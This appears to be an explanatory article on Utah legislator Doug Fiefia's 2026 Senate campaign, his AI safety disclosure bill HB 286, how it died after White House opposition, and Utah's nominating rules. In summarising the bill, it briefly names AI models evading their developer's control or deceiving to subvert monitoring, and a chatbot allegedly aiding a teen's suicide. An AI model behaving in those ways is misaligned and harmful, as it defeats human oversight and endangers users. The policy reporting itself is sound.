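# Doug Fiefia's campaign for AI regulation in Utah Republican politics, 2026

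## Doug Fiefia, Dan McCay and how Utah Republicans choose a nominee

Doug Fiefia, a former Google salesman, is a Republican state representative from Herriman, a suburb south of Salt Lake City. He made regulating artificial intelligence (AI) a centerpiece of his 2026 campaign for the Utah Senate. On June 23 he beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. In November he defeated the Democrat, A. Dane Anderson, by about 55% to 45% in preliminary results, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. He is now senator-elect.

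Four months before the primary, the White House called Doug Fiefia's main AI bill, HB 286, "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed. The bill died, but Fiefia won, which shows that a Republican could defy President Donald Trump on AI and win. It is harder to establish whether he won because of it. Any answer has to start with the two candidates and Utah's unusual way of picking a nominee.

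### From Google to the Utah House

Fiefia's parents emigrated from Tonga in the 1970s. He grew up in South Jordan, Utah, served two terms as student body president at Utah State University and later took an MBA at Rice University, according to Future Caucus' *Representative Doug Fiefia (R-UT)*. His career has been in technology sales, where he led teams at Google and at Workday, a business software company. He also owns a small construction firm that finishes basements. Fiefia is the legislature's best-known critic of the AI industry, and *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026), an Associated Press profile, reports that he now works for a Utah cloud computing and AI company.

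At Google, Fiefia rose to manage a team that helped other companies use the firm's early AI model, and what he saw there disturbed him. He told Riccardi that Google was worried about making money, "not doing right for the human race," but he described no particular incident or technical failure. A year earlier, in a May 2025 interview for KSL's *He once worked for Big Tech*, he said instead that he left because of the amount of personal data Google collected and his realization that users "were never the customer" but the product. The two accounts are compatible, since both describe a company that puts revenue ahead of its users. But both are his own, and Google did not respond to KSL's request for comment. They explain his convictions well enough but provide little evidence about the safety of Google's AI.

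On most other issues Fiefia is a conventional conservative. KSL found a campaign website that declared him anti-abortion, pro-business and pro-gun.

Fiefia took office on January 1, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Doug Fiefia*, as the member for House District 48, which includes residents of Herriman, Riverton and South Jordan. Riccardi wrote in April 2026 that he was trying to move up "after a single session in the House," but he had served in two by the time of the AP profile. The Guide to the Utah Legislature, a statistical reference site, lists 2025 as his first session, and Dunphey (2025), in *Utah lawmaker tapped to lead national AI task force*, described him in July of that year as fresh from it. His second was the 2026 session, when HB 286 failed. Both sessions fell within his first term, because Utah House terms last two years.

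### The Utah Digital Choice Act

Fiefia made his name in that first session with HB 418, the Utah Digital Choice Act. It applies to social media companies and gives their users two kinds of control:

- **Data portability.** Users must be able to delete their data from a platform, or download it and transfer it to another one.
- **Interoperability.** Companies must make it possible to communicate across platforms, much as a person with one email provider can write to a person with another.

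Fiefia won over less technical colleagues by comparing HB 418 to the federal Telecommunications Act of 1996, which lets customers keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. The bill passed with near-unanimous support from both parties. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, picked it when asked for the biggest win of the session.

The act, which BillTrack50's *Doug Fiefia* lists as "Data Sharing Amendments," concerns social media, but its sponsor drew a lesson from it for AI. He told KSL that government had waited too long on social media, that children's mental health had suffered for it, and that a similarly "reactive approach" to AI would come too late. He also made a case for the law that a Republican audience could accept, arguing that people own their posts and data, and that even believers in the free market should object when a company takes them.

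### The task force, preemption and Utah's own AI office

In July 2025 Future Caucus, a bipartisan nonprofit that supports younger lawmakers, named Fiefia co-chair of its new National Task Force on State AI Policy, which has no power to make law. His co-chair is Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont who has also worked in technology. Dunphey reported that the task force would hold public hearings and confidential briefings and write a policy memo for lawmakers around the country. Priestley told Riccardi that members use video conferences and group chats to share ideas for bills and to deal with the lobbyists who oppose them.

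One member, the New York Democrat Alex Bores, wrote an AI law that his state adopted in 2025. He ran for Congress the next year, and by mid-April a pro-AI campaign committee had spent $2.3 million against him. Such spending usually comes from a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate it with candidates.

Congress could also preempt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. Republicans in Congress tried something close to this in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's "big, beautiful bill." The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but the Senate took the moratorium out. Trump later issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and funding penalties, and the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered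 too burdensome, with room for some rules on children and copyright.

Fiefia had opposed the moratorium from the start, arguing that states adapt to new technology faster than Congress does. His disagreement with the administration over who should regulate AI predates HB 286 by most of a year, so he probably didn't adopt his position for the senate race.

In 2024 the Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs a "learning laboratory," where it studies particular uses of AI with companies and outside experts and then recommends legislation. It can also agree to relax specific state rules temporarily while a company tests a product. Cox defended the state's approach in KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*, pointing out that Utah does not tell AI companies how to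 develop their models. He agreed with the White House that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would set the country back, but he did not want a moratorium to override Utah's laws.

Fiefia's 2026 proposals required more of AI companies than this model did. Doubts about his program came from within Utah as well as from Washington. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that some of the state's top AI policy experts worried the proposals might stifle progress and run afoul of the Trump administration.

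### Dan McCay and Senate District 18

McCay entered the legislature more than a decade before Fiefia. According to his official Utah Senate biography, he was first elected to the House in 2012 and to the Senate in 2018, and he chairs the Revenue and Taxation Interim Committee. He is an attorney with earlier degrees in secondary education and instructional design, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel McCay*.

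Dan McCay focused on taxes. The *Legislative Record* on his campaign website leads with three bills from 2025, on property tax relief, the review of income tax credits and the sales tax. KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary* also presented tax cutting as his record. He was skeptical of AI regulation and told Riccardi it was a good thing that HB 286 had died.

Fiefia and McCay both sought Senate District 18, which covers parts of Salt Lake and Utah counties. Fiefia campaigned in Herriman, Riverton, Bluffdale, Saratoga Springs and Draper. Riccardi describes subdivisions and shopping centers between two mountain ranges, and cul-de-sacs full of children on bikes and scooters.

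Nearly all of District 18's Republican voters live on the Salt Lake County side. Utah County's *Summary Results Report* (2026) shows only 408 votes in the District 18 primary, 276 for Fiefia and 132 for McCay, compared with more than 14,000 in the Republican contest for District 21, which lies wholly inside the county. The Utah County portion still matters because a district that crosses a county line falls under different nominating rules.

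District 18 clearly leans Republican. McCay won 66.4% of the vote there in 2022, against 28.5% for the Democrat and 5.1% for the United Utah Party candidate, according to Ballotpedia's *Utah State Senate District 18*. That was the only regular election before 2026 under the current boundaries. McCay had no rival for the Republican nomination that year, so Fiefia's challenge gave McCay his first primary in the district as now drawn.

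Fiefia won by ten points in November 2026, a much smaller margin than McCay's 38 points. Some of the difference was probably due to the national Democratic surge. Winslow (2026), in *After the 'blue wave,' new leadership is chosen on Utah's Capitol Hill*, described that surge, which may also have broken the Republican supermajority in Utah's Legislature. The Republican nomination all but decides who holds this seat in an ordinary year, and even in a bad year for the party, its nominee won comfortably.

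### How a Republican gets on the ballot

Candidates in Utah can seek a place in a party's primary through the party's convention, a petition, or both. The Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office's *2026 Candidate Manual* (2025) required legislative candidates to declare between January 2 and January 8, 2026, and to state their choice of route on the declaration form. The Republican Party also requires its candidates to have been registered Republicans continuously for the previous year.

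**The convention route** begins in March of each election year with precinct caucuses, which are neighborhood meetings of party members. Those present elect delegates, who vote on nominees at the party's conventions. Precincts and counties with more Republican votes get more delegates. Delegates are volunteers, and the Utah County Republican Party's *Before you cast your Primary ballot* (2026) describes five weeks of vetting candidates before the 2026 convention. A candidate on this route is therefore trying to win over a small number of committed people who expect to meet the contenders in person.

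Under the party constitution as last amended (Utah Republican Party, 2025), county delegates choose the nominee for a seat that lies within one county. If the seat spans more than one county, the state delegates who live in the district choose the nominee at the state convention. The McCay–Fiefia contest went to the state convention because the district includes a few hundred Republican voters in Utah County.

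That convention met on April 25 in Orem. The Utah Republican Party's *2026 State Nominating Convention Rules* (2026) gave each candidate for a multi-county legislative seat three minutes to speak and barred absentee and proxy voting. A candidate who reaches 60% on any ballot wins the party's nomination. With more than two candidates, the weakest drop out until two remain. If neither reaches 60%, both go to the primary. KSL reported that Fiefia received nearly 59%, just short of the nomination.

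**The signature route** bypasses the delegates. A candidate for state senate needs 2,000 valid signatures, submitted at least two weeks before the convention. Each signer must live in the district, be eligible to vote in the party's primary and not have signed for a rival. Election officials certify candidates who qualify for the primary ballot the day before the convention, so the delegates cannot remove them.

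The party and state rules appear to conflict. Under the party's rules, a candidate who wins 60% at the convention goes straight to the general election, while the state's manual puts convention nominees on the primary ballot. In practice, a candidate who clears 60% avoids a primary unless an opponent has qualified by signature, in which case they face each other in June. States Newsroom similarly noted before the 2026 convention that delegates can eliminate some candidates but only partly determine who appears on the primary ballot.

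### Who could vote in June

The Republican Party's constitution allows only registered Republicans to vote in its primary, whereas any registered voter may request a Democratic primary ballot, according to KUER's *What Utah voters need to know* (2026).

The deadlines for changing party affiliation matter for interpreting the result. Voters who belonged to another party had to switch by April 1, according to the Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Register to Vote or Update Your Voter Registration*. That was more than three weeks before the convention and two months before county clerks mailed primary ballots. Voters with no party had until June 12 to join one, according to KUER.

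A Democrat who became interested in Fiefia only after the convention therefore could not vote for him in June. Independents could still register as Republicans and vote, and some may well have done so for this race or others on the ballot. But a late rush of Democrats cannot explain a 39-point margin. The voters who removed McCay were registered Republicans, and they did so in a year when their party's president was fighting AI regulation, Fiefia's signature cause.

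## What HB 286 would have required and how it failed

HB 286 would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, follow those plans and tell the state when something went wrong. It was mainly a disclosure bill, with fines for companies that misled the public or broke their promises. The version that reached the House floor, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), is only 13 pages long, and its definitions determine most of what a company would have had to do.

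### Which developers the bill covered

HB 286 used two tests, computing power and revenue.

A **frontier developer** is a company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose AI model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Later work on the model, such as fine-tuning, counts toward the total. Universities are exempt as long as they use such models only for academic research. A firm that builds an app on another company's model is not covered by the bill, however many customers it has, because it did not train the model.

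A **large frontier developer** is one that also had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Nearly all the duties in HB 286 would have applied only to these companies. Because affiliates count, a large technology company could not have avoided those duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

### The public safety plan

Every large frontier developer would have had to publish a public safety plan on its website. The plan deals with "catastrophic risk," which the bill defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

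- the model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and models that merely repeat dangerous information people can already find elsewhere.

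In the plan, the company would have had to explain in detail how it:

- decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies;
- reviews those risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- brings in third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's outputs) from theft or tampering;
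- spots and responds to serious incidents;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it.

HB 286 would have let each developer set its own thresholds for danger and choose its own safeguards, but required it to "implement" and "comply with" the plan it published. AI companies can drop voluntary safety policies when a competitor gets ahead, but under HB 286 a company that ignored its published plan would have broken state law. It could still have changed the plan if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

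### The child protection plan

A large frontier developer would have needed a second plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least one million monthly users and that minors were foreseeably likely to use. This plan would have covered the risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The definition expressly included self-harm.

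This plan would have had much the same contents as the public safety plan, including outside assessment, safeguards and a procedure for incidents, but a different scope. It would have applied to whatever general-purpose model powered the chatbot, even one trained with far less than 10^26 operations, so a large developer could not have avoided it by running its chatbot on a cheaper model. But it would have applied only to chatbots that the developer operated itself. A companion app that another firm built on the same model would have needed no plan, and parents worried about those apps would have had to look to Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438.

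Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the company would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments under both plans, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It could have redacted trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have had to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

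### Incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties

Large frontier developers would have had to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days of discovering them. If a serious incident posed an imminent risk of death or injury, they would have had to tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. Reportable incidents included harm to a minor by a covered chatbot, the theft of a frontier model's weights and a loss of control that injured someone. They also included a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, if this raised the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

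These companies would also have had to send the office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The public might not have seen much of this, because HB 286 would have let the office treat the reports as protected records. Starting in November 2027, the office would have given legislators an annual report with anonymized totals and suggestions for changing the law.

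The bill's whistleblower protections would have applied to more developers than its planning duties. They would have barred frontier developers of any size from punishing employees who made written reports to the state about a violation or a specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a minor. They would also have barred contracts that forbade such reports. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs. The employer could have recovered its own costs if the suit had no reasonable basis or if the employee had knowingly or recklessly made false claims. Large developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on any investigation.

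The state attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation of the planning, disclosure and reporting rules, and up to $3 million for each later one. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) projects $1 million a year in penalty revenue, equal to the maximum for a single first violation. It estimates that the bill would have cost the general fund $105,000 a year, plus $54,800 at the start.

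### What HB 286 would not have done

Under HB 286, the state office would have received reports, but it would have had no power to reject a plan, set a technical standard or stop a release. The bill would not have licensed or banned any AI models, or given parents and users a new right to sue. The office could have set up alternative procedures for companies if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules.

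ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who campaign for online safety, called these requirements "the bare minimum," according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). That fairly describes the demands on any one company's technology, though it is perhaps a less fair description of the paperwork. The first serious dispute about the bill was whether duties like these amount to telling companies how to build AI.

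### How the thresholds would have worked for one company

HB 286 would have applied in full to a company that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, had $600 million in revenue the previous year, and ran a chatbot with two million monthly users, many of them teenagers. If the company's revenue had been $400 million, most of the bill's duties would not have applied.

| Duty under HB 286 | At $600 million | At $400 million |
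|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a public safety plan | Yes | No |
| Publish and follow a child protection plan | Yes | No |
| Publish risk summaries before releasing a model | Yes | No |
| Report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes | No |
| Report every three months on risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for employees | Yes | No |
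| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic or child safety risks | Yes, with civil penalties | Yes, but without civil penalties |
| Leave whistleblowers unpunished, or face their lawsuits | Yes | Yes |

If the chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to self-harm, the company at $600 million would have 15 days after discovering this to tell the state. If it didn't, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. At $400 million, the company would not have to report the incident and would face no civil penalty. An employee who told the state would have the same protection in both cases.

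The size of the chatbot matters less. If it had 900,000 users, the $600 million company would be exempt only from the child protection duties.

The revenue test sets a single cutoff and measures sales rather than investment. A startup could raise billions of dollars and train one of the most powerful models in the world without owing the state a plan until the year after its revenue reached $500 million. The drafters evidently accepted that gap to spare smaller companies.

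### From the unveiling to the House floor

Fiefia unveiled HB 286 on Monday, January 19, the day before the 2026 session opened. Deseret News' *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) reported that month that Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, whom it called the state's "go-to guru on AI policy," had doubts about the bill. Cullimore wanted a "super light touch" on how companies develop AI. He feared that HB 286 would influence the design of future models and could "conflict with the intent of the executive order" on AI that Trump had signed in December. He said the bill needed work but did not declare it dead.

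The bill had more support in the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee. On January 27 the committee replaced it with a substitute and endorsed it 8 to 0, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). The substitute did little to address Cullimore's objections. It kept the thresholds, duties and fines of the original, which the Utah Legislature published under the same title on January 19. It mainly added an account that would have directed penalty money to enforcement, and it named a Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell.

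HB 286 came up on the House floor on February 5. Fiefia told his colleagues about a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He said the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols" (Utah Public Radio, 2026). HB 286 would have made such protocols legally binding. House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means holding it in its place on the calendar without a vote. The House never took it up again.

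### The White House letter of February 12

A week later the White House put its opposition in writing. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with state and local governments. The office said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." It did not say which provisions it objected to or give a legal reason.

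The letter went to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House. He was a sensible choice because HB 286 would have needed the Senate next and he already had doubts about it. House members also had less reason to defy the president over a bill that Cullimore might block anyway.

In the roughly two weeks before the letter, White House officials spoke privately with Fiefia several times and urged him not to move the bill, a source told Axios. The source said the officials offered no specific changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that one had made clear there was nothing Fiefia could do to satisfy him. The talks produced no compromise text, and the committee's January substitute remained the only substitute version of the bill.

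Fiefia at first said publicly that he appreciated the White House's engagement and hoped for common ground. By late March he was blunter, telling NPR (2026) that his bill never got a vote because the administration intervened. An anonymous White House official replied that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections. That may be literally true, since the letter does not mention children. But the White House had rejected a bill with a child protection plan at its center, and according to the account given to Axios, it never offered to accept that part without the rest.

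### What gave the letter its force

A White House letter has no legal power to veto a state bill, prevent a vote on it or cancel a state law. Preemption requires a federal statute, or another federal rule with the force of law, that conflicts with or displaces the state's law. Even Congress cannot give state legislatures direct orders about which laws to pass, the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018).

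The letter could warn Republican legislators of trouble to come, and Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, made that warning credible. The order threatened states' federal funding and directed the Justice Department to form a task force that would identify state AI laws at odds with the administration's approach and challenge them in court.

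An executive order instructs federal agencies, so it does not strike down state laws by itself. The Justice Department would still have had to persuade a court that HB 286 was invalid, and it could not have sued until Utah enacted the bill. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) pointed out that the order concerns laws rather than pending bills and that California and New York were the most likely first targets. Colorado was the only state the order named. A lawsuit against Utah was therefore a fairly distant prospect in February 2026. With the letter, the administration could act before the bill became law, when it did not need a legal argument.

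Senate leaders told Deseret News in January that the White House had "backed away" from suing over Utah's existing AI rules. Passing HB 286 after an explicit warning could have put that understanding at risk. No one in the leadership is on record giving this as the reason for shelving the bill, but it would explain why a one-sentence warning was enough to stop it.

Fiefia's allies could reply by citing Section 8(b) of the order, which lists child safety among the kinds of state law that the administration should not ask Congress to preempt. More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states cited this language in a March 3 letter asking Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

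Their argument was politically awkward for the White House but legally weak. The child safety exception limits what the administration proposes to Congress. As Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* explained, it does not exempt every state law that invokes child safety, and officials appear to have kept the discretion to challenge laws they consider onerous. Half of HB 286 was also not specifically about children. Its public safety plan covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which fall outside the exception.

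The National AI Framework, which the administration later proposed to Congress, binds no state until Congress passes a law. But it gave officials a more positive answer to critics than the February letter had. When Axios asked in April about the pressure on Republican states, a White House official said the administration was "proud" of the framework and described its contacts about state bills as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities.

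### Where and when HB 286 died

HB 286 died in the House. One account of the bill has it failing in the Senate, whereas Mintz had it awaiting a House floor vote on February 27. The Legislature's list of actions, which the bill-tracking service PRIA reproduces in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, settles the matter:

- **January 20:** the House introduces the bill.
- **January 27:** the committee endorses the substitute.
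- **February 5:** the bill reaches the House floor, and the House circles it.
- **March 3:** the House sends it from the floor calendar back to the Rules Committee.
- **March 6:** the House strikes the enacting clause, without which a bill cannot become law, and files it with the bills that did not pass.

The bill trackers of BillTrack50 and the advocacy group Better Utah don't show HB 286 reaching the Senate. The confusion about where the bill died probably arose because the White House wrote to a Senate leader and Fiefia's other AI bill died in the Senate.

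HB 286 had already stalled when the White House memo arrived, which complicates the account that the memo killed the bill. Utah Public Radio placed the memo a few days before Snider's motion, but the memo is dated February 12 and the House circled the bill on February 5. Private pressure might still explain the delay, because the conversations Axios described probably began around the end of January or the start of February, but Snider might equally have had his own reasons.

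The letter's effect is clearer after February 12. A circled bill can come back to the floor, and this one had a unanimous committee vote behind it and about three weeks left. ParentsRISE! wrote to the governor and legislative leaders, pleading with them to move it forward. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Governor Spencer Cox pushed back against the administration's interference in state AI policy during an appearance in Washington on February 19. He did not get the bill a vote. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on the same day that the 50 Republican legislators wrote to Trump.

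HB 286 was probably in trouble before the White House wrote and had no realistic chance afterward. The White House's calling the bill "unfixable" mattered more than its saying it was "opposed," because Fiefia could have amended the bill and tried again after an ordinary objection. In KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, he described the bill as "meant to start an important conversation," a more modest claim than in January, when he had presented it as urgent.

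### HB 438, the companion chatbot bill

Fiefia's second AI bill of the session, HB 438, got much further. It dealt with companion chatbots, which offer users friendship, romance or emotional support. Fiefia based it on recommendations from the state's AI office, and Cullimore predicted in January that the Senate would probably support it because it focused on consumer protection.

As introduced, the bill regulated the product more directly than HB 286 did. The Utah Legislature (2026) lists requirements for suppliers to:

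- adopt safety protocols for dangerous situations, submit them to independent evaluation and report publicly on how well they work;
- tell users that the chatbot is not human;
- keep harmful material away from minors;
- stop selling or sharing minors' personal data with third parties.

The bill would also have restricted unsolicited messages meant to draw users back and advertising inside conversations with minors. Chatbots not designed for emotional engagement would have had a safe harbor. BillTrack50's summary of the bill also lists mandatory breaks for minors. The state's Division of Consumer Protection would have enforced the rules with fines.

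HB 438 cleared its House committee on February 12, the same date as the White House letter about HB 286. The full House passed it 68 to 1 on February 20, according to PRIA, and a Senate committee endorsed it 5 to 1 on March 2. On March 5 the Senate adopted a substitute version of the bill, then voted it down 15 to 12. The House filed it the next day, alongside HB 286.

Not all of Fiefia's difficulties with AI legislation came from Washington. The White House letter concerned only HB 286, so it does not explain HB 438's defeat. Officials may have lobbied senators privately, or the pressure over one Fiefia bill may have hurt the other. But HB 438 was narrower, had a stronger claim to the order's child safety exception, and had near-unanimous support in the House, and it still fell three votes short of the 15 it needed.

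## The arguments for and against defying Trump on AI

The White House memo gave no reasons for opposing HB 286, so the arguments against the bill come from administration officials' statements about state AI laws in general, and from the Utah Republicans and industry representatives who objected to the bill itself. They disagreed with Fiefia about who should regulate AI, what his bill was for and how much it would harm Utah. Some conservatives were also suspicious of the groups that had helped him.

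### One national standard or fifty state ones

The administration wants Congress to write a single set of rules for AI. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that companies need certainty about how they can develop their products, which he called "something only congress can provide." He hoped to avoid a "patchwork," the critics' word for AI rules that differ from state to state. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a Model Republic commentary sympathetic to HB 286, recounts a warning from Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, that 50 sets of rules would hurt small startups in particular. (Trump has since named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump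 names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).) The White House also argues that a patchwork would handicap American companies competing with China.

Riccardi counted more than 1,000 state proposals on AI in April 2026. But most proposals never become law, and the most significant laws so far, in California and New York, both deal largely with disclosing catastrophic risks. HB 286 followed them closely enough that a company with a safety plan for California could probably have reused most of it in Utah, though the company would also have had to write a child protection plan, which Utah's bill added. The patchwork argument is therefore fairly weak against HB 286 alone, but stronger if 50 states each copy a law and add something to it.

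The China argument is harder to assess, because the memo contained no estimate of what HB 286 would cost a company or how much it would slow one down. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has strongly supported Trump, questioned whether the concern was sincere. He told KUER that Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen export controls on Nvidia's chips to China, which Toscano considered a much bigger risk to national security than Fiefia's bill. "So they want it both ways," he said. Toscano may be right that Sacks is inconsistent, but that doesn't show the China argument is wrong.

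Fiefia supported a federal standard, but said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) that "silencing states is not the answer." He objected that Washington wanted states to stop legislating before it had anything to replace their laws. He told NPR that Congress was so gridlocked that "they not only will not act, they can't act." Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also wanted states to keep their power to legislate until a strong federal law existed, though she generally disliked patchworks of state laws.

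Fiefia has mostly been right about the timing. In late November 2026, nine months after the memo, the main federal proposal on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, was still only a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the proposal, which has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor in the House. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as HB 286 and also covers risk disclosure and incident reports. So at least one Republican in Washington was willing to regulate what Fiefia had wanted to regulate, as long as Congress did it.

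Fiefia also objected on constitutional grounds. When Trump signed the December 2025 executive order, Fiefia called it "an overreaching act" that disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025) quotes him insisting that any national standard go through Congress, with full debate, rather than through an order that threatened states' funding "with no federal standard to replace it with." This is a good argument against governing by executive order but a weak one against an act of Congress, because Congress can preempt state law when it regulates interstate commerce, which plainly includes selling AI models across the country. Fiefia conceded this by asking Congress to act. Against an act of Congress, his case rests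 on practical arguments: states are closer to the people affected, can change their laws faster and can try out policies that others then copy or avoid.

Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, made a different conservative argument in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). He wrote that multinational companies often follow the strictest rules they face anywhere, so if Americans write none, they may end up living under rules from the European Union or China. This argument supports a federal law as much as a state one.

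### States' rights under a Republican president

In April a Republican activist at a backyard meeting in Riverton asked Fiefia about defying the administration. He answered that defending states' rights mattered most under a president of one's own party, because that showed the principle was real, Riccardi reported. Republicans who object to federal interference only under Democratic presidents can be accused of defending their party rather than the states.

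The obvious argument against defying Trump is that a party can't govern if its members decide for themselves when to be loyal. A February opinion article in Deseret News (2026) that urged legislators to pass HB 286 called loyalty "a very important political virtue," but argued that it should run both ways and that the White House had broken its side of the bargain. The executive order had won over some doubters with assurances on child safety and a focus on "woke" rules in Democratic states, but the first state to feel real pressure was Republican Utah.

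Other Utah Republicans shared Fiefia's view. In 2025 he wrote a letter to Utah's US senators against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and House Republican leaders were among the legislators who sent it, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. That November, or at the very start of December, twelve Republican legislators signed another letter against an attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Most of them risked little by defending the state's right to pass AI laws in general, but to pass HB 286 they would have to use that right after the White House had told them not to.

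Governor Spencer Cox also defended states' right to legislate on AI, but his argument only partly covered HB 286. *'States must act'* (Cabrera, 2025) reports that in December 2025 he told technology executives he would "much prefer" a Congress that could pass a bill, but that if it could not, "the states must act." In February, a week after the memo, he supported both Trump's ambition for American AI dominance and state safety rules. Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) reports that he distinguished between a company developing a model to compete with China and one selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state," and said he would step in against the latter. He predicted that the Supreme Court would back him.

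Cox distinguished between building AI and selling it to the public, which he thought states could regulate. HB 286's child protection plan would have fit that view. The public safety plan is harder to reconcile with it because it extended to a company's internal use of its own models. Cox rebuked the White House over who should decide AI policy, but he did not quite endorse everything Fiefia had proposed.

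Two other Utah leaders mentioned national security. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had raised such concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz went further and suggested that the bill involved "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). The text of HB 286 does not support his claim, since it placed no duties on the federal government and made allowances for national security. A milder, more reasonable objection is that a small state office is an odd place to collect sensitive reports on whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

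### A child protection bill or an AI safety bill

Fiefia usually introduced HB 286 by talking about its effect on children. According to *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (Cabrera, 2026), he told the January committee hearing about Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide he blamed on a rushed release by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He later described Raine on the House floor as well. Raine's family is suing OpenAI over his death, so Fiefia was presenting as fact a claim that a court had yet to decide.

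McCay thought this was misleading. He noted that the bill went beyond child safety to include whistleblower protection for AI workers and public disclosure of risks, as Riccardi reported.

McCay was right about the bill's contents. The Utah Legislature's text of the version that reached the House floor lists ten things a company must explain in its public safety plan and seven in its child protection plan. Four of the bill's 14 sections deal only with whistleblowers. The catastrophic risks it covers have no special connection to children, and a legislator who had heard only Adam Raine's story would not have expected much of what the bill contains.

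But Fiefia was open about the rest of the bill. His press release, reproduced in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, begins with "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and mentions public safety alongside child protection throughout. At the hearing he said that, under the bill, companies would explain how they would keep both children and the public safe. He also pointed out that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part, because other states did not require one. So children were central to his case for the bill and to its most original provision, though less than half of its text was about them.

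McCay's two examples are also weaker than they look as evidence that the bill had strayed from its purpose. HB 286 proposed to protect children through disclosure, and its whistleblower section also covered reports of threats to children. Without that section, the state would have had to rely on companies to report their own failures.

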